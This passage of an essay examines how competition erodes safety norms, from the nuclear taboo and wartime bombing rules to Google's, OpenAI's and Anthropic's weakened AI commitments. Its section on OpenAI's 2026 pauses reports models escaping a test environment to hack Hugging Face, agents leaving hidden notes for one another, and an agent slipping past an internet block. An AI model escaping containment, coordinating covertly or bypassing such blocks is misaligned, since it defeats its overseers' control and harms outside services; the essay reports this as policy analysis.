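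This conflicts with the British case less than it seems to. In 1955 Britain was a shrinking empire that already had troops and treaties on several continents, so it had little room to take up new interests. A rising state has more room to do so. Rising states may also be the most likely to build a bomb, in which case some of the widening of their interests would have happened anyway.

### How South Africa gave its weapons up

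South Africa's white-minority government built six nuclear weapons in the late 1970s and 1980s, while fighting in Angola against forces backed by Soviet weapons and Cuban troops. In *Nuclear Reactions* (2021), Bell finds that the government fought more aggressively there once it had the bomb. If the war went badly enough, it planned to hint at the arsenal or reveal it, hoping that Western governments would then step in to help.

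By the end of 1988, Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola. F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in September 1989 and soon ordered officials to dismantle the country's nuclear weapons. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk told the public about the weapons programme in March 1993. No other state has built its own nuclear weapons and then given all of them up.

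Both the circumstances and the president had changed, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The threat had faded, and the bomb had become an obstacle to ending the country's isolation. Some observers also suspect that white leaders did not want to pass the weapons on to a government elected by the black majority. Any of these explanations could be true without anyone having changed their mind about nuclear weapons. But holding the bomb for a decade had not made it an end in itself, at least for this government, which got rid of it when it stopped being useful.

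One case out of ten is not very reassuring, though. The other nine states still have their weapons, including some built against enemies that no longer exist.

### The taboo that grew after 1945

Tannenwald (2007) argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* that the United States became less ready to use nuclear weapons over time, which suggests that possession does not always loosen restraint. In August 1945, a Gallup poll found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings of Japan. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Harry Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his permission, and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

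The restraint was not secure at first. In 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Two years later, Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use them as one would use a bullet. But no president used them in Korea, Vietnam or the 1991 war against Iraq, and by the later wars most senior officials hardly treated using them as an option.

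Tannenwald thinks that fear of retaliation, the usual explanation, only partly explains why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945. The Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949 and few ways of hitting America for years afterwards, and neither North Vietnam nor Iraq had one. In her account, protest movements and governments without nuclear weapons turned them into a separate category of weapon that civilised states do not use. Some officials came to share this view, while others, like Dulles, merely had to plan around it.

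Restraint grew after the acquisition of nuclear weapons, but much of the pressure for it came from people who did not hold them. The restraint also applied only to using the weapons, while the American stockpile grew from a handful of bombs in 1945 to more than 31,000 warheads in 1967.

Paul (2009), in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, prefers to call non-use a tradition, and argues that leaders held back mainly because using the bomb would have damaged their country's reputation and set a precedent that others might follow. Leaders' reasons for restraint matter for predicting what they would do under strain. A leader who thinks nuclear use is wrong in itself will refuse even when it looks useful, but one who worries about reputation may use the bomb if the military advantage is large enough.

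### Would the public keep to it?

For *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) surveyed ordinary Americans. Participants read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a site in Syria. The military could attack with nuclear or conventional weapons, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, 19 per cent of participants preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance of success was only 45 per cent, 51 per cent preferred the nuclear strike.

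Most people who changed sides, then, weighed their aversion to nuclear weapons against military success. Many of those who still objected mentioned the precedent that using the weapons would set for attacks on the United States and its allies. This concern is closer to Paul's tradition than to Tannenwald's taboo.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) gave survey respondents a choice resembling the one Truman had faced. In the scenario, Iran had attacked an American warship, and a ground invasion had stalled. The United States could push on to Tehran and lose 20,000 more American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender with a nuclear strike on the city of Mashhad that would kill 100,000 civilians. About 56 per cent preferred the strike, and 48 per cent still did when the expected death toll was two million. When conventional bombs would kill the same 100,000 people,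 about two-thirds preferred to bomb the city, so making the strike nuclear reduced support by roughly ten percentage points.

These results concern noncombatants as much as nuclear weapons. They also complicate the finding, from research on precision weapons, that people now expect armies to spare civilians. Participants in the precision-weapons experiments were judging strikes in which few Americans died. When the lives of 20,000 American soldiers were at stake, many people no longer held to that higher standard.

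Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022), in *Kettles of Hawks*, ran similar surveys in Britain, France and Israel and found no firm taboo among the public there either. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, are more hopeful. They repeated the Iran experiment and found that support for the strike fell when they prompted people to think about the ethics or law of killing civilians. An actual decision to use nuclear weapons would presumably provoke arguments about ethics and law, which survey stories normally leave out. But an actual war would also provoke fear and anger, and nobody knows whether these would affect public support more than the arguments would.

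The more basic reply is that leaders, not the public, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) examined records of Cold War games in which American officials and experts acted out international crises. The players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even though nobody would die in the simulations. Their reasons included reputation, the risk of escalation and moral discomfort, often in combination. The taboo may be stronger among the leaders who would make the decision than among voters.

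That is reassuring only while such people are in charge. The surveys suggest that an American president who used a nuclear weapon to save American soldiers could expect considerable public support at home. The taboo would then depend on foreign opinion and on the convictions of a few officials, whom a single election can replace.

The taboo against using nuclear weapons also had advantages that AI developers' safety commitments lack. Everyone would know if a state had used a nuclear weapon, so no government could break the taboo gradually or deny having done so. A developer often judges for itself whether its model has reached the level at which a safeguard applies. A state also gets most of what it wants from a nuclear weapon by frightening its enemies, without ever firing it, while a developer gets very little from a model it never runs.

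## How competition favours those with looser commitments

A developer that holds back a model loses revenue and gives its rivals an advantage, because they keep selling and can spend what they earn on chips and researchers for their next models. Over several years, this can change which values are common in an industry even if every company keeps the values it started with.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that careful firms hold half of a market and that time spent on testing limits their growth to 60 per cent a year, while the rest grow by 80 per cent. The careful firms' share falls to about 36 per cent after five years and 24 per cent after ten. By then they are about 110 times their original size, so their managers may not feel that they are losing anything. If careful firms delay each release by twelve weeks and the others don't delay at all, the average delay across the market, weighted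 by sales, falls from six weeks to just under three over the ten years, even though no firm has changed its policy.

The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that markets reward firms that happen to use profitable practices, whether or not anyone chose the practices for that reason. This process weakens safety norms only if caution slows growth and firms keep their policies long enough for the difference in growth to add up. How much caution slows an AI developer is unknown, and testing might speed growth if it makes the product more reliable.

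Competition can also weaken the penalties for breaking a norm by shrinking the market share of the firms that follow it. If those firms hold half the market, they can set an industry standard and embarrass a rival that ignores it. If their share falls to a quarter, they have less influence over customers and legislators. A careful firm may then loosen its own policy to keep up. Anthropic draws on the same concern when it argues that a developer pausing alone would help careless rivals.

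### A race between teams that all fear disaster

Rivalry can make a team take risks even if it dreads an accident. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a single race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

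Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is low, the teams differ little in capability, so cutting safety has more effect on who wins.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all *n* teams have chosen the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

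*s* = μ / (*en*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ at 2 and maximum enmity, two teams choose full safety. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Halving the enmity among the five cuts it to 20 per cent.

More information increases the danger. With μ at 2 and maximum enmity, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
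|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety to compensate if that capability is low. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To win, the second team would have to lower its safety to just under *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. Winning this way would be worth almost *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, while a lead of 1 allows full safety.

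Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut back on safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

In the model, rivalry changes how much a team gives up by being cautious (*C* in the first section's calculation), but not what the team values. The model leaves out regulators and agreements. It also assumes that teams weigh risks accurately, which the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment did not seem to do. Secrecy is less attractive outside the model because, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, it makes it harder for teams to build the trust that an agreement would need.

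### Competition over centuries

In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said that competition also explains why technology sometimes seems to drive history. Critics of technological determinism have argued that a technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replied that military and economic competition "forces us through". A society can ignore a new technology, but if a neighbour gains an advantage from it, it must eventually adopt the technology or lose resources to that neighbour.

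Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, restricted gunmaking and kept most foreigners out. Dafoe overstates the effect when he says that Japan lost the technology of firearms, since the historian David Howell has shown that farmers kept many guns to protect their crops from animals. But Japan did fall far behind Western armed forces. In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and demanded that Japan open to trade. Fifteen years later, reformers overthrew the shogunate and began copying Western industry and weapons. The shoguns had kept up their restrictions for more than two centuries, but this depended on stronger states leaving Japan alone.

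The sea gave Japan much of that freedom, so the mechanism should be weaker where a society is hard to attack or has few rivals. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined in modern times. Historians also tend to find that people had real options when they study single decisions, but that the options converged when they compare societies over centuries. A developer's decision about its next release is closer to a single decision. In *No True Scotland*, the blogger criticalmaas collects examples of premodern societies whose technology diverged in surprising ways and argues that more paths were viable than people assume, though it's unclear how much these cases reveal about today's connected economies.

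Competition can also change the behaviour of people who never lose a contest. Leaders imagine what a rival might do to them and adapt beforehand, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing aeroplanes. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection. Including it makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because a leader who simply wants national greatness can cite the same imagined rival.

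### Do values follow energy?

The archaeologist Ian Morris argues more broadly in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that competition between societies selects the values that suit their way of capturing energy. In his account, as summarised in a critical review by Pitetti (2017), foragers value equality and tolerate a good deal of violence. Farming needs a large workforce and a complex division of labour, so farmers come to accept hierarchy and tolerate less violence. People in fossil-fuel societies generally prefer equality again and tolerate very little violence. A farming society could hold other values, but it would be less likely to survive.

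The same book includes four replies to Morris. The classicist Richard Seaford objected that classical Athens lived by farming but does not fit the farming type, and that Morris had mistaken the competitive ideology of modern capitalism for a law of history. The historian Jonathan Spence found that Morris's account gave no sense of what it was like to live in these societies. Morris answered that all scholarship simplifies and that the only question is how much. He dismissed the charge of ideology and credited people's common sense, by which he meant their ability to learn from experience.

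The philosopher Christine Korsgaard raised the deeper problem that the value people place on a king's authority seems to work only while they misunderstand why they hold it. People who accept his authority believe he has a right to rule. If they came to think this belief merely suits farming, they would have less reason to obey him.

Morris illustrates his theory with a research trip to Kenya. He arrived determined not to employ poorly paid local people, but found he could not manage without help and hired women to fetch water and cook. He took this as evidence that values follow circumstances. Pitetti replies that Kenya belongs to the same fossil-fuel economy as England, and that Morris had relied on poorer people's labour in both places but noticed it only in Kenya. A simpler reading is that his values stayed the same while his constraints changed. Even if Morris is right about the last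 twenty thousand years, selection between whole societies is too slow to explain why a company revises its policy after three years.

### From Roosevelt's appeal to the burning of Tokyo

Wars test commitments faster. On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Franklin Roosevelt appealed to the warring governments not to bomb civilians in unfortified cities. His message, published in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, called the practice "inhuman barbarism". *Air Bombing*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, says Britain and France welcomed the appeal and Hitler accepted it unconditionally. Within two weeks, Hitler's headquarters announced that German forces would bombard open towns in Poland, which The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1939) took as his real answer. That December, in *Statement Discouraging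 the Sale of Airplanes to Belligerents Who Bomb Civilians*, Roosevelt (1939) pressed American manufacturers to consider such bombing before selling aircraft abroad.

On the night of 9 March 1945, American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people. By August they had firebombed more than sixty Japanese cities.

Selection inside the air force partly explains this. General Haywood Hansell, who commanded the bombers in the Mariana Islands, preferred daylight attacks on specific factories, but cloud and high winds spoiled most of them. In January 1945, Henry Arnold, the head of the army air forces, replaced Hansell with Curtis LeMay. LeMay's own precision raids did little better, so he sent the bombers in low at night with incendiaries.

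But competition with Japan explains less than one might expect. By March 1945 Japan had lost most of its navy and could not bomb American cities on any scale. The United States had the kind of lead that lets a team in the race model choose full safety. Its leaders wanted to end the war without invading Japan, and Arnold was also competing at home. He had to justify a very expensive bomber, and he hoped decisive results would win the air force its independence from the army. Values may also have changed. Most Americans approved of the atomic bombings that August, though years of war had given them many other reasons to approve.

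### The order to sink merchant ships

The United States had long defended the right of civilian ships to sail safely, and German submarine attacks on merchant ships helped bring it into the First World War. In 1930 it signed a treaty that generally barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship before the people on board were safe. But on 7 December 1941, the navy ordered "unrestricted air and submarine warfare" against Japan, as HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan* recounts.

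*Execute against Japan* (Holwitt, 2008) shows that the order, issued less than five hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, was more than an angry reaction. The Naval War College and experienced submariners had argued for unrestricted warfare months earlier, as Doughty (2016) notes in a review of the book. Japan depended on imported oil, and a submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship could be rammed or shelled. In an example of Dafoe's vicarious selection, American planners expected heavy losses under the old rule and decided to drop it before they had lost a single submarine to it.

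In Holwitt's account, US naval leaders despised unrestricted submarine warfare and chose it reluctantly. After the war, the United States went back to defending freedom of navigation. Both suggest that the country's incentives had changed rather than its values. The rule against such warfare still lost some of its force. At the Nuremberg trials, Admiral Chester Nimitz stated that the US Navy had waged it in the Pacific from the first day. The judges then declined to base any of the German admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of submarine law.

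### Leaving the landmine treaty

The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans anti-personnel landmines, which keep killing civilians long after a war ends. More than 160 states joined, and none left until 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines across Ukraine. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and promised to keep obeying the other laws of war.

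Of the three cases, this one shows the effect of competition most clearly. A stronger neighbour that had not accepted the limit had just invaded another country, and the governments openly gave that as their reason for withdrawing. They had new evidence about the threat, so a change in their beliefs is enough to explain the withdrawals, even if they cared about civilians as much as before.

Competition alone did not determine which states left the mine ban treaty, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed. Norway had hosted the negotiations that produced the treaty's text, so leaving would have damaged its reputation more than other states', and its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long. Finland's border with Russia is more than 1,300 kilometres long, and the Finnish army had relied so heavily on mines that Finland did not join the treaty until 2012. Under the treaty, a state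 at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war is over. This rule obstructed Ukraine's attempt to leave in 2025 but did not prevent neighbours of Russia that were at peace from leaving.

### Why armies kept the ban on gas

Between the world wars, governments condemned poison gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. Only the limit on gas survived the fighting between Britain and Germany. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro examines why. The submarine rules were precise and widely accepted but collapsed early, so the strength of the rules can't explain the difference. Fear of retaliation isn't enough to explain it either, because both countries also feared retaliation for bombing cities but bombed them anyway.

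Legro's explanation is each service's organisational culture, its settled idea of how to win a war. Britain's air force had built its identity around bombing the enemy's homeland, so it was readier to attack cities than the German air force, which mainly supported armies. German submariners had prepared to attack merchant shipping. Neither army had much use for gas, which slowed its own troops and fitted badly with its plans. Officers therefore neglected gas and gave their governments little reason to break the rule against using it.

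The American raids on Japan are harder for Legro to explain. The US air force's doctrine favoured precise attacks on industry, but its commanders burned cities once those failed. Culture seems to have delayed the change without preventing it. American forces did continue to refrain from using gas, even though Japan had little ability to retaliate against the United States.

If Legro is right, a developer facing competition should be more likely to keep a promise not to help customers make nerve gas than a promise to delay its releases. Few employees want to sell help with nerve gas, but much of the staff works on getting models released.

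### When competition rewards restraint

The result of the market illustration depends entirely on which firms grow faster. If customers trusted the careful firms more, so that those firms grew by 85 per cent a year while the rest still grew by 80, the careful firms' share of the market would rise to 57 per cent after ten years. Selection would then make caution more common, again without anyone changing their mind.

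Insurers and rivals can help to keep a company careful about safety. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's reactors. Joseph Rees, who studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), found that managers feared one more serious accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry. The utilities' joint insurer made membership a condition of cover, so a careless company risked losing its insurance. But most of these companies had regional monopolies and could share safety lessons without helping a competitor, whereas AI developers sell to the same customers.

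Regulators can reverse the pressure more directly by controlling access to a market. *Trading Up* (1995), by the political scientist David Vogel, described how carmakers that had met California's strict emission limits had less to fear from similar limits elsewhere, and sometimes had reason to support them. Controlling access works only if the market is too large for companies to abandon. Developers might release new models later in a small country with strict AI rules.

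Allies can reward restraint too. In the first months of the Second World War, Britain held back from bombing German cities partly to keep American sympathy. It loosened the policy in May 1940, when Germany was overrunning France and the Low Countries and American goodwill no longer seemed to justify the military disadvantage.

A comfortable lead allows an actor to show restraint but doesn't make it do so. The leading team in the race model uses its lead to improve safety because a disaster would hurt it as much as anyone. American commanders in 1945 had a far larger lead but less self-interest in restraint, because the civilians it would have saved were Japanese.

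## What AI developers have done with their safety commitments

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, researchers and chips, and since the start of 2024 each has withdrawn or weakened a public promise. A simple theory of competition would predict this, but not that OpenAI would twice stop training its most capable models in 2026 without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

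### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In the spring of 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, and about a dozen resigned. That June, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that included a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". The list ruled out weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance tools "violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

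In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles. It also said it lacked some of the certifications the contract required, so the principles may have cost it less than the withdrawal suggests.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed its list of AI products it would not make. In its new principles, it promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with international law and human rights. This process could approve almost any product. In a blog post, James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work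 together, including on national security.

Pichai ran Google both when it made the commitments and when it removed them, so a change of leadership can't explain the removal. Hassabis had signed a public pledge in July 2018 not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. Changed beliefs may explain part of the decision. After 2018, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine and Chinese AI developers came much closer to matching American ones, which gave Google's leaders new reasons to want well-armed democracies. But those reasons don't explain dropping the surveillance commitment, because it already allowed any surveillance that respected international norms.

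The penalty for breaking the norm had also fallen. In 2018, Pichai gave way to protesting engineers whom he could not easily replace. In April 2024, after large layoffs across the industry, Google dismissed about 50 people over sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was becoming a major buyer of AI. In July 2025 it gave Google a contract worth up to $200 million, and that December the Pentagon offered its staff Google's Gemini models on a new internal platform. The 2018 principles might have allowed both deals, so the deals do not prove that Google now builds what it once refused to build. Incentives are enough to explain why Google removed the list, but it would also have done so if executives had stopped objecting to weapons work.

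### How OpenAI loosened its rules

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses along with weapons development. OpenAI then removed the mention of the military but still told customers not to "develop or use weapons". It said it wanted rules that were easier to remember and apply. It also said some national-security work fitted its mission, such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That December, it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, to improve defences against drones.

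OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk from any model that reaches a "High" level of capability in areas such as cyberattack before releasing it. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. In April 2025, the company added a clause that allows it to adjust these requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger in the world has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

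These conditions would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose that safeguards could be scored out of 10 and that OpenAI required an 8. If a rival released a similar model with safeguards worth 2, OpenAI could go down to 3 and still be the more careful of the two, provided it judged the added harm to be small. This is the marginal-risk argument again, and it has some merit. But OpenAI would make that judgment itself, at a time when it was losing customers to a rival.

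In October 2025, OpenAI turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public mission alongside profit. Since 2019 it had capped what investors could earn, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. The new structure removed the cap. The non-profit received about 26 per cent of the company and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI said it made the change because people investing large sums wanted ordinary shares.

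OpenAI also changed the mission in its tax filings. The mission had been to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, it was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". This change is weaker evidence of new values than it seems, because OpenAI's 2018 charter already used the newer wording.

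Money probably explains most of these changes, because each generation of models cost far more to train than the last. But changes in personnel may have mattered more at OpenAI than at Google. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. OpenAI relaxed its rule on military use less than two months later. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who had co-led its research on controlling future models, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". No public evidence connects the new directors with the change to the military rule, and boards do not usually write usage policies, though the order of events suggests a link.

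### The two pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the AI agents had been leaving one another notes on a message board for months without employees knowing. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which models improve by trial and error, for two weeks. This was the first time it had paused development over safety, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

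OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also cited the dangerous hacking ability of Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

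Forlini notes that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level, so the if-then commitment seems to have worked roughly as intended, delaying the model without stopping it. OpenAI had released Astra by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

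On average, the new safeguards added 20 per cent to the computing power needed for parts of training. With a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI could therefore do about 17 per cent less of that training, at a time when it could not serve everyone who wanted to pay.

The second pause followed a smaller incident on 20 September, when an agent that should have had access only to a stored copy of the web found a gap in the system that blocked internet addresses and sent questions to a public chatbot. Automatic monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run stopped only after two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The procedures OpenAI had announced in August required employees to stop a run immediately if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

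IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its safety case, the argument it had relied on to judge the training safe, "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI extended the pause to training, evaluation and tool use for all of its most capable models, and resumed after 1 October. During the pause, it also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised concerns. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

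OpenAI then wrote broader rules in November. *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's employees, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

These rules still leave OpenAI a good deal of discretion. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Under the Preparedness Framework, executives can reject the internal safety group's advice, though a board committee oversees their decisions.

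A change of beliefs fits the pauses best. Both followed new evidence about what the models could do, and the incident behind the second seems to have hurt nobody. A company worried only about its image could have fixed the gap and restarted the run. Incentives had changed too. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that another break-in would have been especially embarrassing for a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

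The timing doesn't fit an influx of more cautious people. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that several senior safety and ethics staff had recently left OpenAI, including the previous head of safety systems. There is also little sign that OpenAI's final values changed. OpenAI listed three main goals in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* in September, and the first still involved building an automated AI researcher.

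### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise that it would not build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund traced how the exceptions to this commitment grew. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when "a clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

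Under the second version, published in October 2024, an ordinary competitor could now release Anthropic from its promise if that competitor had no equivalent safeguards and was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds. Anthropic would then also urge the US government to act. Many people still believed the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

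Anthropic also adjusted smaller rules around the time they began to constrain it. In 2024, it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of its policy extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushed tests are worse. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its next security standard had to protect against, and it put that standard into effect the same month. Both changes may have been sensible, but its reason for the longer interval was not based on anything it had learned about the danger.

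Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but changed a future requirement to protect its models from theft by governments into a recommendation for the whole industry. It argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

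The two versions can lead to the same safeguards if rivals are careless, but they have different defaults. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and had to justify lowering them. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead, so the weaker safeguards stay in place if the company does nothing.

In exchange, Anthropic promised more openness. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which covers its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk, and explains why it decided to proceed. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it says are not "hard commitments", and publicly grades its progress on them. Outsiders have to review a Risk Report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a significant amount from the public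 version.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and came to see it more favourably. They compared three options:

- Anthropic could keep the promise and actually pause, which by its own reasoning would put less careful developers in front.
- It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that each model added little risk.
- It could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks.

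They preferred the last option. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought dropping the promise mattered less than it appeared to. Still, they expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they feared other companies would copy the weaker commitment without copying the openness. They also thought a company that blamed competition should push harder for regulation.

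Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but did not commit to doing so. Later that month, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, the power to request an outside review of Risk Reports. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May and was in force that summer, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

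Two weeks before it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that it was finding it harder to be confident that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed that threshold, the policy then in force required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Version 3.0 removed this threshold, kept the higher one, and only recommended that the industry make a similar case.

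The timing fits two explanations. Anthropic may have learned that nobody could measure the threshold reliably, or it may have dropped a rule that was about to become burdensome. In the company's favour, it had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for its most capable new models, even though it did not think they had reached the threshold. A change of staff is less likely to explain the rewrite, because Holden Karnofsky, who led it, had publicly argued for if-then commitments in 2024, before joining the company.

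OpenAI's pauses partly test Anthropic's reasoning. They show that a leading developer can stop alone for about two weeks and remain a leading developer. But Anthropic had promised to stop for as long as it took to put adequate safeguards in place, which could be years if they had to keep out the best hackers a government can employ. The pauses also raise the question of whether version 3.0 should cover cyber operations. Anthropic removed references to them, perhaps because it thought they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but six months later a model's skill at hacking was one of OpenAI's reasons for slowing down.

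On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers also cited the dropped promise to pause, and by 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures. Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0 answer part of the charge, because a company that thinks others will build dangerous AI anyway can warn against it and still want to build it first without contradicting itself. This doesn't show that the belief is correct, and the belief is very convenient for a company that sells AI.

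The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably did not all object to the same thing. The number of signatures is better evidence that Anthropic has lost trust than that its values have changed.

### Who left and who stayed

Jacob Coxon spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and posted on X that "neither company is acting responsibly". *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes him accusing both of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan.

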